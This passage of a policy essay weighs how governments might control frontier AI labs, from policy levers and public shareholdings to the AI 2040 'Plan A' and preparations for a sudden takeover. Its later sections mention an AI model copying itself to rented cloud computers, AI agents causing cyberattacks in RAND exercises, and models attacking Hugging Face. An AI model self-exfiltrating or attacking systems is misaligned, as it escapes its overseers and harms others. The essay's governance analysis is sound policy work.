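| Management | Government liaisons work inside each lab, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. | Officials choose directors and executives, as at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. |
| Operations | Labs report large training runs and name their main customers. | A public agency allocates computing power or becomes the only distributor of advanced AI. |
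| Security | Key researchers need security clearances. | The government classifies research, restricts researchers' travel or conscripts them. |
| Finance | The government buys a minority stake. | The government caps investors' returns or buys the whole company. |

Under lighter measures, such as pre-release testing and the White House Accord, a lab's managers still make most decisions and private investors keep their shares. The state can stop any activity its measures cover, including training runs if it bans them or requires a license for them.

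Cheng and Katzke argue that the US government can meet its security needs in nearly every situation by combining policy levers, and would nationalize only as a last resort. They illustrate this with three fictional cases. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top American researchers, so Washington restricts where key researchers may work and places liaisons in the labs to identify who they are. In 2029, the government responds to intelligence about Chinese drone swarms by demanding military work from the labs, taking seats on their boards and requiring permits for advanced chips. In 2035, a biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups, so the government buys the start-up, moves its staff into a national AI agency and bans similar private research.

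The last case counts against their claim because the government ends up nationalizing a company. A start-up is much cheaper to buy than a frontier lab, but the case suggests levers may not satisfy officials who think private possession of a technology is itself the danger. The claim is more convincing when officials want a lab to do something specific, such as protect its weights or turn away a customer.

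A combination of government controls can also amount to ownership. If officials chose a lab's chief executive, approved its customers and capped its profits, the shareholders would own little more than a limited claim on its income.

Officials would choose these levers for national security, so the levers would probably help most against theft and misuse. Cheng and Katzke expect that Washington will not slow frontier AI unless China joins an agreement, so the government might have the power to halt training but not use it to prevent loss of control. The response in their 2029 case would speed up a military race and give security agencies more power, and Cheng and Katzke leave open what checks could contain that power.

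### A company with shareholders around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes strengthening the owners' rights instead. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. The host government (the United States in his main example) could still block the development or sale of something unsafe. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or make foreign shareholders sell. Bostrom thinks today's industry already roughly fits this model, so his proposal is partly an argument against moving away from it.

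The model appeals to people who fear concentrated power because it creates a "dual veto". A risky step would need the consent of both the company and its host government, whereas a state project would need only the government's. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, in which it refused uses of Claude that officials wanted, shows how a company's veto can work. But two vetoes don't help when both sides want to go ahead. In a race, a lab wants revenue and officials want to stay ahead of China, so the model protects less against loss of control than against concentrated power. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

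He also argues that worldwide shareholding would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude about 96% of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. A project that only Americans owned, in equal shares, would score about 0.96. Worldwide stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

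That comparison makes Bostrom's model look better than it is, because it measures wealth and not votes. In his example, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If a company issued a million one-vote shares and 1,000 of the 1,000-vote shares, the owners of the 1,000-vote shares would have half the votes and about 0.1% of the profits. Bostrom wants votes spread widely too, but founders have strong reasons to keep them.

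Making the government's promise believable is harder. An AGI company might earn enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work, which would make it more tempting to seize than a defense contractor. Bostrom suggests protecting it with treaties, overseas holding companies and data centers in several countries. He also describes a kill switch that would shut down data centers unless enough foreign governments kept sending coded approval. He hopes rich and powerful shareholders would defend the company against seizure.

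These protections create safety risks. Storing model weights in several countries gives spies more places to attack. Shareholders influential enough to prevent a seizure could also fight an expensive order to halt training. Foreign voting rights would also conflict with current American practice, since officials can block foreign purchases of sensitive companies or restrict what foreign investors may see and decide.

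Chinese investment in American AI companies would probably have little effect on the risk of war. Investors would gain from the companies' success, but the US government could still refuse to sell China the best AI. Bostrom accepts that China would therefore keep its own projects, and hopes only that it might pursue them less urgently.

He also accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very rapidly. The government might then need officials inside the company, a permanent oversight board or a formal partnership. His model would depend on some of Cheng and Katzke's heavier levers just when investors most needed to trust the government's promise.

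### Partnerships between governments and companies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies build frontier models together. He compares this with the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor and allies share the cost. Allies that contribute more get more technology, more chances at subcontracts and earlier access.

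The companies would stay private and could profit from the project. The data centers would be in the United States, and American agencies would run their security. The US government would make the final decisions. Allies and companies would probably have no vote, but they could object or withdraw.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resisting misuse. He ranks it second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. He reasons that a president could not easily plan a surprise attack if allies and companies had to take part, and that partners would demand evidence before agreeing to a risky decision.

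These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and the allied project's high marks for safety depend on how much real power allies would have. They could not outvote Washington. Their strongest leverage is that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make essential chips or chipmaking equipment, but the Asian allies rely on American military protection and might not dare to withhold supplies.

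Belfield also expected the cost of frontier AI to outgrow almost any company's budget, which would make a shared project attractive. That argument has weakened as big technology companies have raised their AI spending to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

If the partnership did well, it could later absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers might sell their best chips only to it. A plan that avoids nationalization would then end in consolidation, with most of the dangers of a single project.

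Forethought's coalition project would also be a monopoly, but it would give allies votes. *An international project to develop AGI* bases the design on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The new body would own the models and hire one or more private companies to develop them. The founding members would be the United States and eight other countries, chosen for their close intelligence ties with Washington or their role in making chips. All members would ban training runs above 10^27 floating-point operations outside the project unless the project approved them.

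The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other founders would together hold 15%, bringing the total to 67%, just over the voting threshold. The United States would therefore need the support of nearly all of them or of some later members.

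The United States could still reach two-thirds of the vote by itself, because companies could buy part of the remaining equity without getting votes. If they bought all of the 23% set aside for later investors, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. Only the separate requirement for the founders' agreement would then restrain it.

Forethought would back up the votes with physical controls. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. These measures would guard against one country seizing control. The monopoly would also leave time to slow down. The proposal acknowledges that Washington might reject the kill switches, and suggests a weaker version in which each country could destroy only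 its own chips.

The effect on China is less clear. China could invest and join, but any country that tried to train its own large models without permission would lose all AI trade with the members. Chinese leaders might think that joining would mean accepting permanent American leadership.

The author has since become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. Forethought said in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it did not plan to continue most of this work.

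The third template is the Apollo program, which *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) recommends over the Manhattan Project. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Each program cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, roughly $100 billion today, but Apollo was public and civilian. An AI equivalent of Apollo would fund useful applications in health and education, research into alternatives to current AI methods, safety testing, shared data and new power plants.

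Chessen and Martell think secrecy would destroy public trust. They point to nuclear power, which they say caused only 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years but suffered from its association with the bomb. They also hope that a peaceful scientific program would alarm China less.

The proposal has little to do with who controls the labs. Private companies would presumably keep their models, and the government would gain influence through funding but no new power to stop a training run. The program might reduce the risk of losing control of AI by paying for safety research, or increase it by speeding up development. Apollo is an odd model for avoiding a race, since the United States created it to beat the Soviet Union to the moon. That race was far less dangerous than one to superintelligence, because losing it did not threaten a country's survival.

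### Public shareholdings

In 2026 politicians on both the left and right supported government stakes in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax that AI companies would pay in stock, giving the public voting shares and board seats. Days later, on 5 June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes him as saying, "It would be a beautiful thing." OpenAI reportedly offered a 5% stake, worth about $25 billion at its October 2025 valuation.

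A non-voting stake would give the government income but no control over safety. The government could collect dividends and profit from a rising share price, but its shares would not let it choose directors, inspect an unreleased model or stop a training run. Regulators might still do those things, but would not need shares to do them.

A government stake in an AI lab might weaken regulation. Suppose a safety order would cost the lab $10 billion in profit. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the government would lose $2.1 billion in tax. It would also lose its share of the remaining $7.9 billion, about $0.4 billion with a 5% stake or almost $4 billion with a 50% stake. Tax therefore already gives the government a financial reason to protect profits, and only a large stake would add much to it. Unlike tax, which applies to every company, a stake in one lab would also give officials a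 reason to favor that lab over a safer rival.

Sanders's version would give the government real influence. With half of the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority, and its directors might learn of problems that a lab had kept from regulators. But a lab's share structure could reduce that influence. Under the structure in Anthropic's October filing, half of the ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the votes, because of the founders' special share.

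Voting shares would also give power to whoever cast the government's votes. An independent public fund could check both the founders and the White House, whereas a presidential appointee would give the President more influence over the labs. If safety were the main aim, a golden share would fit better. It could give the government a veto over specific decisions, such as releasing a model that had failed its safety tests, without a claim on profits. No kind of stake would do much to protect model weights or reassure China.

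### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario called Plan A, in which the companies stay separate while the United States and China jointly monitor data centers. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few factories make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the power demands of large data centers, and move them to sites that both countries could inspect. The paper estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

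Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but only below a capability ceiling that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts, and researchers would spend years using those systems to work on alignment. Labs would have to publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, though 80,000 Hours notes that data centers serving customers would remain private. The plan would ban the release of model weights.

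Shareholders would still own the labs, and managers would choose products and customers. Regulators in both countries could ban dangerous training methods. Each country could also destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down. In theory, the deal would address all four dangers by slowing development, tracking chips, reducing the reasons to race and letting more companies catch up with the leaders.

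Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, called Plan A "de facto" nationalization. He objected that it would force companies to give up intellectual property, restrict what they could research and shut down most training compute. In his view, states have caused far more of history's horrors than companies have. He argued that the plan's inspectors would look for countries breaking the deal but do little to stop governments from abusing their new powers. Krier would rather have society muddle through, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

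*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the plan does not propose nationalizing any company. It argues that the government could already see what happens in data centers if it wanted to, and that "the President can hijack a company using the DPA" (the Defense Production Act). Plan A would let the public and other countries see the same things, making it harder for officials to bully a lab in secret. The response agrees that profits would fall sharply at first. It also favors giving companies less reason to invent better algorithms, because nobody can take back an algorithm once it has spread.

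The reply exaggerates what a president can do today, since no court has approved using the Act this way. A commenter on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* similarly argued that using such powers reduces a president's political support and may fail in court. The commenter also thought Plan A sounded like de facto nationalization.

Krier is right that the plan would take a lot from the owners. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote that full transparency would mean forcing companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property. The employee expects a more limited system of outside audits instead. Companies might also demand compensation for their trade secrets.

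Nationalization would give the government control of what it took. Under Plan A, the training methods would go to everyone, including the government's critics and the labs' competitors, and officials would not run the companies. "Heavy regulation with some expropriation" describes the plan more accurately.

Much of the disagreement depends on how powerful AI will become. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that the critics' position makes sense if AI is a normal technology, but not if superintelligence is possible by 2030. He did not know which was true. That uncertainty affects which stance to choose, because Plan A's drawbacks would start immediately, while its main benefit depends on superintelligence being close.

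There are also practical objections. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that an alarmed president could not simply reorganize private data centers and bind the country for a decade. Congress and the courts would be obstacles, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out that the plan describes in detail how the two governments would watch each other, but includes no procedure for settling a dispute about what to forbid. If persuasion failed, each side could only bargain or threaten to destroy the other's chips. That threat would have the same weakness as deterrence by sabotage, because neither side could be sure when to act. A country that depended less on AI might even gain from destroying everyone's chips.

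Kokotajlo answered that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He thought even a loose arrangement would be better than the current situation, and that several governments sharing power would be much less bad than one dictator. He may be right, but leaders in Washington and Beijing would want to know how they could be outvoted before they agreed to make themselves vulnerable.

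### Stable arrangements or steps toward a takeover

An arrangement is more likely to last if someone other than the US government can make a takeover costly.

| Arrangement | Who could stop a dangerous training run | Who could resist a US takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Combined levers | The US government | The labs, Congress and the courts |
| Open global investment | The company or its host government | Investors, and countries that host data centers or hold keys |
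| Allied partnership | The US government | Allies that supply chips and equipment |
| Intelsat model | The US through its majority, or founders using the kill switches | The other founders |
| Apollo-style program | The labs, unless Congress adds new powers | The labs, Congress and the courts |
| Public shareholding | The government, if it has enough votes or a veto | Other shareholders and the courts |
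| Plan A | US and Chinese regulators | China, along with American courts and Congress |

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that AI companies could stay privately owned under a deal with China. The reader argued that a government would only make such a deal if it believed superintelligence was near and dangerous, and that a government that believed this would not leave superintelligence with companies. In an election dominated by AI, a promise to take over unpopular companies would also be a simpler message than a promise of joint inspections.

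Private contractors build US nuclear missiles, but the government owns the warheads and the laboratories that design them. It could similarly take custody of the most dangerous AI models and leave the companies that trained them in private hands. This would still be a large transfer of power, and it would be hard to limit if a lab's most dangerous model was also its most valuable product.

State involvement can prevent the crisis that would make officials want a government takeover, but it also gives them the staff and knowledge to carry one out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without close oversight there is a 30% chance of a crisis that leads to an attempted takeover, and half of such attempts succeed, so the chance of a takeover is 15%. If oversight halves the chance of a crisis but raises the success rate to 80%, the chance of a takeover falls to 12%. If oversight cuts the chance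 of a crisis only to 20%, with the same 80% success rate, the chance of a takeover rises to 16%.

Partial state involvement has not always led to nationalization. The large defense contractors have stayed private for decades despite close government control, and Intelsat's member governments privatized it. But in September 2008 the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac within days of deciding that they could not survive alone, and it still had control more than a decade later. Both were shareholder-owned companies whose debts investors expected the government to cover. Partnerships and large public stakes in AI labs carry a similar risk, because they would expose taxpayers to a lab's failure and so give officials another reason to intervene.

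Gradual growth in oversight therefore looks less likely to lead to nationalization than a sudden crisis is. Of the arrangements in the table, combined levers are the easiest to start but offer the least protection in a crisis, because every outside check on them is domestic. The Intelsat model offers much stronger protection, but the US government would first have to accept foreign kill switches.

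Plan A depends on a treaty partner that may leave. As Astral Codex Ten points out, Russia and the United States let New START, their last nuclear arms treaty, lapse in 2026 after tensions over Ukraine, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down within a few years. If a deal on AI collapsed, the US government would still have inspectors, monitoring equipment and a record of where almost every advanced chip was. Officials would be better placed to take over the labs than before the deal, and a new race against China would give them a reason to do it. Any agreement would need to specify who keeps those records and powers when it ends.

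## Can planning for nationalization make it more likely?

A collapsed AI treaty could leave officials with inspectors and records that make a government takeover easier. A written plan for nationalization might also make one easier, even if its writers hoped nobody would use it. The fear is that the plan becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people believe nationalization is coming and act on that belief. This objection applies to both Aschenbrenner's call for a state project and Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards for one, though probably not to the same degree.

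### How a plan could help bring about a takeover

Officials short of time often choose from whatever ideas are ready. Michael Kuiken, vice chair of the US-China commission, used to be national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. In Texas National Security Review's *25 Years of the US-China Commission* (2026), he recalls that he could rely on the commission for ideas, and that a senator could say 12 commissioners from both parties had already approved them. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken says the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, which targets Chinese biotechnology companies, came from the commission. But a ready-made idea also needs a sponsor, and Congress has not funded the AGI project that the commission proposed two years ago.

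A plan can also discourage opponents by making a takeover look certain. Suppose five senators could block a takeover together, but each thinks the other four have given up. Each then has little reason to fight, and the takeover goes ahead although all five opposed it. According to Forethought, inevitability is a common argument for pushing to merge the labs early, so believing a takeover is certain can even lead opponents to help bring it about. A plan for something that might happen carries less of this risk than a forecast with dates, like Aschenbrenner's.

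Comparing AI to a weapon supports the case for a government takeover, because no government leaves nuclear weapons in private hands. The labs' own warnings can have the same effect, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has accused the labs of inviting nationalization.

Legal drafts let a government carry out a takeover sooner once it wants one. In July 2008 the US treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, asked Congress for authority to put public money into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He argued that he would be less likely to use this power if markets knew he had it. The President signed the law on 30 July, and the government took control of both companies on 7 September. The law made a quick takeover much easier, although the companies' losses would have forced some response without it. A ready-made AI statute could do the same, but it would also give officials limits on the government's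 powers that they could copy.

### Securitization

In international relations, "securitization" is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat. Someone with authority declares that the survival of something, usually the state, is in danger. If the relevant audience agrees, it accepts measures it would normally reject, such as detention without trial in response to terrorism.

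Whether a danger gets this treatment depends on more than its size. If air pollution from a power station near a border killed ten people a year in the neighboring country, hardly anyone would expect that country to bomb the station. But if a missile fired from the same place killed five, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.

That example comes from a 2024 forum critique of *Situational Awareness*, which argues that the essay helps create the dangerous world it describes. The critic relies on a doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers responded to ten threats to humanity. The powers tended to fail when they saw the issue mainly as a contest between nations, as with the attempt in the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control. They did better when they accepted that the danger was shared, as with the ozone hole.

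By the critic's count, Aschenbrenner's essay uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It uses "existential" three times about the race with China, but only once clearly about the risk that AGI poses to humanity. Once officials think that national survival depends on AI, the critic expects them to rule out a moratorium or a joint international project and to be reluctant to use any lead for safety work.

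Word counts are a crude measure, since an essay written for Washington policymakers will use their vocabulary. Sears's cases also differ in more than their framing. Industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer fairly cheaply, whereas atomic weapons offered a military advantage however people talked about them. The critic's preferred alternative, in which governments treat AI as a threat to everyone, might prevent a race, but it would also justify extraordinary powers, such as an enforced halt to development, and so might not prevent state control.

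A later, more practical forum essay argued that it was probably too late to keep AI out of security policy, but that people could still influence which parts of AI officials treat as threats, such as the open release of dangerous models rather than every advance. The way a plan is framed also influences officials. A proposal about protecting model weights gives them a reason to guard the weights, while a proposal about beating China gives them a reason to take charge of the labs.

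### The reception of *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's essay is the best available test of these worries. It compared AI to a weapon, presented a state project as nearly inevitable, described what the project would look like and reached powerful people. Fortune (2025) reported that policymakers and national security officials, whom it did not name, circulated the 165-page essay after its release in June 2024. Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. In August 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) disputed the essay's case that AGI was imminent. The rebuttal appeared in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, which suggests that specialists thought the essay worth answering.

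Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune that the essay had struck him as one that would lead a general to conclude, "This requires action." He later worried that people who want to speed up AI whatever the consequences would use it, whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them.

The US-China commission called for its Manhattan-style program five months after the essay came out, and some safety advocates quickly suspected a connection. The only known links are their timing and subject. *America's Superintelligence Project* mentions both documents and credits the essay with bringing a long-running Silicon Valley idea into the mainstream, but does not say that the essay led to the commission's proposal.

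Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners. He argued that China's progress might surprise the United States at any time, and that the country should not count on its intelligence agencies for a warning. He did not mention the essay in the published interview. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported a related reason, that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. The USCC chapter containing the recommendation drew partly on a hearing in February 2024, four months before the essay. It also drew on conversations with experts, some of whom could already have read the essay when they were consulted.

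The commission could easily have found the idea elsewhere. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. That year, according to a New Yorker report cited in the article, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many people in Washington policy circles came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance.

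The essay may still have made a state project easier to explain and more respectable to propose. An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken the common wisdom inside the labs and packaged it well. Nobody can say how much that influenced the 12 commissioners.

The results so far count against a strong version of the self-fulfilling prophecy. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach 2026) found that by May 2026 most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure in Aschenbrenner's essay had come true or were on track. Most of its political prescriptions had not been followed, and in some cases the US government had done the opposite, as when it loosened export controls. If such a widely read argument for a state project has not produced one in over two years, a technical paper on oversight boards is unlikely to do so alone. But the essay could still influence policy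 in a crisis, when officials remember what they have read.

### The case for having a plan ready

The prospect of a crisis is also the best argument for planning. Astral Codex Ten defends publishing Plan A by citing the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready at that point prevails. If he was right, advocates who keep quiet leave officials to choose among other people's plans.

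Some of those plans include little about safety. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the US government had it than China's. He acknowledged risks but said the country would have to confront them along the way. His commission's proposal had also left out loss of control.

Silence would be hard to maintain in any case, because anyone who warns officials that AGI could be catastrophic also tells them that it could be powerful. After the commission's announcement, one forum user told safety advocates that they should have expected it after years of telling people that superintelligence was close and immensely powerful. Another asked whether they were supposed to lie.

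Planning could also reduce the chance of a government takeover. Officials who know only the Manhattan Project model may copy it in an emergency. If they had seen Cheng and Katzke's list of policy levers, they might settle for security rules and resident inspectors instead.

But a government in a crisis can adopt only part of a plan. A president would probably welcome emergency powers more than a board able to overrule him. If advocates draft both, officials might use the powers and discard the board, in which case the plan would have made a takeover easier without making it safer.

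### When planning pays

A simple model with invented numbers shows which of these considerations matters most. Let p be the chance of a takeover if nobody plans for one, and d the amount by which planning raises that chance. On a scale from 0 to 100, let M be the value of a future with no takeover, U the value of an unprepared takeover, and P the value of a prepared one.

Without planning, the expected value is (1 − p)M + pU. With planning, it is (1 − p − d)M + (p + d)P. Subtracting the first from the second shows that planning pays if

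p(P − U) > d(M − P)

The left side is the improvement in takeovers that would have happened anyway, and the right side is the loss from the extra takeovers that planning causes.

Suppose p is 0.2, M is 60, U is 30 and P is 50. The left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 10d, so planning is worthwhile if it adds less than 40 percentage points to the chance of a takeover. If preparation raises the value of a takeover only from 30 to 32, the left side falls to 0.4 and the right side rises to 28d, which lowers the limit to about 1.4 points.

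The table gives the limit for other values of p and P, with M still at 60 and U at 30.

| Chance of a takeover without planning | Limit if P = 50 | Limit if P = 40 | Limit if P = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 points | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 40 points | 10 points | 1.4 points |
| 50% | No limit | 25 points | 3.6 points |

The answer therefore depends on how much preparation improves a takeover. P can be low even when the plan is good, because officials may not follow it. If following a plan would raise the value of a takeover from 30 to 50, but there were only a one-in-ten chance that officials would follow it, the average value would be 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 32. An advocate with a good design may gain more by finding officials willing to use it than by refining it.

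The model leaves out harm that planning might do even if no takeover happens. According to the securitization critique, talk of national survival makes cooperation with China harder in every scenario. If planning lowered M from 60 to 57 in the first example, the limit would drop from 40 points to about 23. This is a reason to avoid talk of a race, which a plan for safeguards usually doesn't need.

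A full takeover looks unlikely in the next two years, so the top row of the table is probably the most relevant. A technical design probably adds well under a percentage point to the chance of a takeover, judging by the small visible effect of Aschenbrenner's far more prominent essay. Planning would then be worthwhile if there were a fair chance that officials would use the design, but not if they were almost certain to ignore it.

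### Public and quiet planning

Quiet planning, through private briefings and unpublished drafts, adds less to the pressure for a takeover than public planning does. It does not lead the public to expect one, demoralize opponents or give Beijing a statement to react to. But the difference may be smaller than it seems, because a private briefing can present the option to the few people able to choose it.

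Public plans get more criticism, which can raise P. *AI 2040* was public, so readers noticed within months that it had no dispute procedure. In a confidential memo, the same gap might have remained until officials tried to use the memo.

Private influence can also damage trust when outsiders describe it later. Transformer reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded two research organizations that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on AI, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The article cites a WIRED report that traced the 2022 chip export controls to several officials who had overlapped at one of the two research organizations and at the White House science office. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

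That was ordinary policy work, but some safety advocates disagreed with the result. After the commission's announcement, one wrote that he had expected the export-control work to worsen an arms race. Secret plans to take over private companies would cause far more anger if they leaked. Lab employees might stop talking to the planners, and officials' opponents would have reason to distrust the planners' other advice.

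It is therefore usually better to publish the safeguards and the reasons for them, and withhold only details that would help a spy or saboteur. The Harrises did something similar by redacting their report. Advocates who also brief officials in private could disclose this and show their drafts to people who oppose a state project.

A draft order for seizing a lab is harder to justify, because any president could use it if it were published, and outsiders could not check its limits if it were secret. Government lawyers could write such an order quickly, so advocates who hope to avoid a takeover would do better to spend their time on the safeguards.

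## How could advocates prepare for a sudden takeover of the labs?

Preparation matters most if a takeover comes too fast for anyone to draft safeguards. In a hypothetical case, a frontier lab discovers on a Monday that a model still in training has copied itself to rented cloud computers. On Thursday, the FBI learns that Chinese intelligence also has the model's weights. The following week, a cyberattack that nobody can trace shuts down payment systems in several states. On day 12, the President orders the Energy Department to take custody of the three strongest American models, and the labs' frightened chief executives agree to pool their work under its direction. By day 20, officials control the data centers and have classified the research, while lawyers have only begun to argue over whether the order was legal.

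*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises on a similar crisis, in which four groups of players acted as the President's senior security advisers. The players faced a massive cyberattack and learned, about a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. They also thought the United States had no plan for finding and shutting down the compromised systems, and many pointed out that most AI talent works in private labs. A government in that position would have an obvious reason to take over the labs.

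### Custody of the weights

The Energy Department would first need somewhere to put the models. In a 2026 study of automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a partial solution. It recommends that defense and intelligence agencies and government testers build a prototype computing cluster at security level 4 or 5, so that labs could move highly sensitive model weights there in an emergency. The study cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version.

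Those estimates are for a facility that runs finished models. In the hypothetical case, the escaped model is still in training, so officials would have to stop the training run or let it continue in the lab's own data center.

An easier preparation would be for each lab to keep a current list of every copy of its most dangerous weights and everyone who can open them. This is an inference, not a published proposal. Without such a list, officials could not tell whether they had secured every copy.

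### Authority over a training run

A lab's head of safety can stop a training run before a sudden takeover, but afterwards she may believe she needs permission from an official nobody has appointed yet. Hastings-Woodhouse designed her emergency pause for a project with a settled structure, which the new project would not have yet.

A short interim rule could cover the gap. This is again an inference, but the rule might let anyone who could stop a run before the takeover still do so, and require written approval from both a named official and the lab's safety lead to restart it. Restarting would be harder than stopping because a mistaken restart could be impossible to undo, while a mistaken stop wastes only some expensive computing time. Each stop could lapse after 72 hours unless a second person backed it, so that one nervous employee couldn't halt the project indefinitely.

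The official who approves a restart would need evidence to base the decision on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) recommends writing prototype safety cases now to find their flaws, even if this sometimes shows that no adequate case is possible. A further inference is that, in a takeover, a new operator would have to be able to use the safety case without help from the people who wrote it.

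A lab might argue that a model is safe because a second model monitors all its output and staff check whatever the monitor flags. That argument fails if officials move the model to a classified network without the monitor, even though the model itself hasn't changed. A safety case meant to transfer to new operators would list such conditions on its first page.

### Clearances and access for safety staff

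Once officials classify the research, people without security clearances lose access to it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can get either, and past drug use may disqualify some applicants. Even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months.

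Suppose a lab has 40 safety researchers, 18 of them non-citizens, and four of the 22 citizens already hold the right clearance. On day 20 those four can keep working. The other 18 citizens may have to wait until the following year, and the non-citizens have no way to return.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national AI reserve corps of specialists whom the government would vet and clear in advance. They would train together and have job protection like military reservists. The institute also suggests "zero-hour" contracts, which keep experts on retainer until a crisis. Contracts could avoid some obstacles to hiring, such as conflict-of-interest rules, which are a particular problem for lab staff who own shares in their employers.

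These proposals are meant for AI emergencies in general. We infer that they could also keep a seized lab's own safety team at work, but they would not help the non-citizens. Labs could keep more of them at work by agreeing with officials beforehand which safety research can stay unclassified.

Researchers with security clearances might still be unable to do their jobs. A forum post, *Implications of the AI security gap*, describes how strict security could slow experiments, stop researchers from exporting large amounts of data and keep them from using the newest models to speed up their work. Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, may suffer most because its data can reveal a lot about the weights. Before a takeover, a safety team could list the minimum access it needs to models, logs and computing power, then test whether it can work within those limits. Otherwise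 security officers will set the limits during a crisis, with no reason to know what the team needs.

### Outside evaluators, Congress and whistleblowers

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, were given the job of evaluating what had gone wrong. They could lose that role in a takeover. In his 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht argues that classification reinforces itself, because once important information is secret, intelligence agencies can say that only they have the knowledge and security to handle AI, and outsiders don't have enough information to dispute this.

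Leicht would keep civilian agencies involved and build up independent evaluators until they are clearly better at testing than the National Security Agency. That would weaken the case for moving all testing inside the government, but he admits that none of his proposals would withstand a government determined to defeat them. Even skilled evaluators can do little if their staff are not allowed inside, so they would probably need cleared staff and signed contracts before the crisis, which goes further than his proposal.

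Outside researchers would not be enough to keep power in check. In one ending of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in external researchers, who help solve the alignment problem. A small committee then ends up controlling the resulting superintelligence. The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates how a merger could prevent loss of control and still concentrate power.

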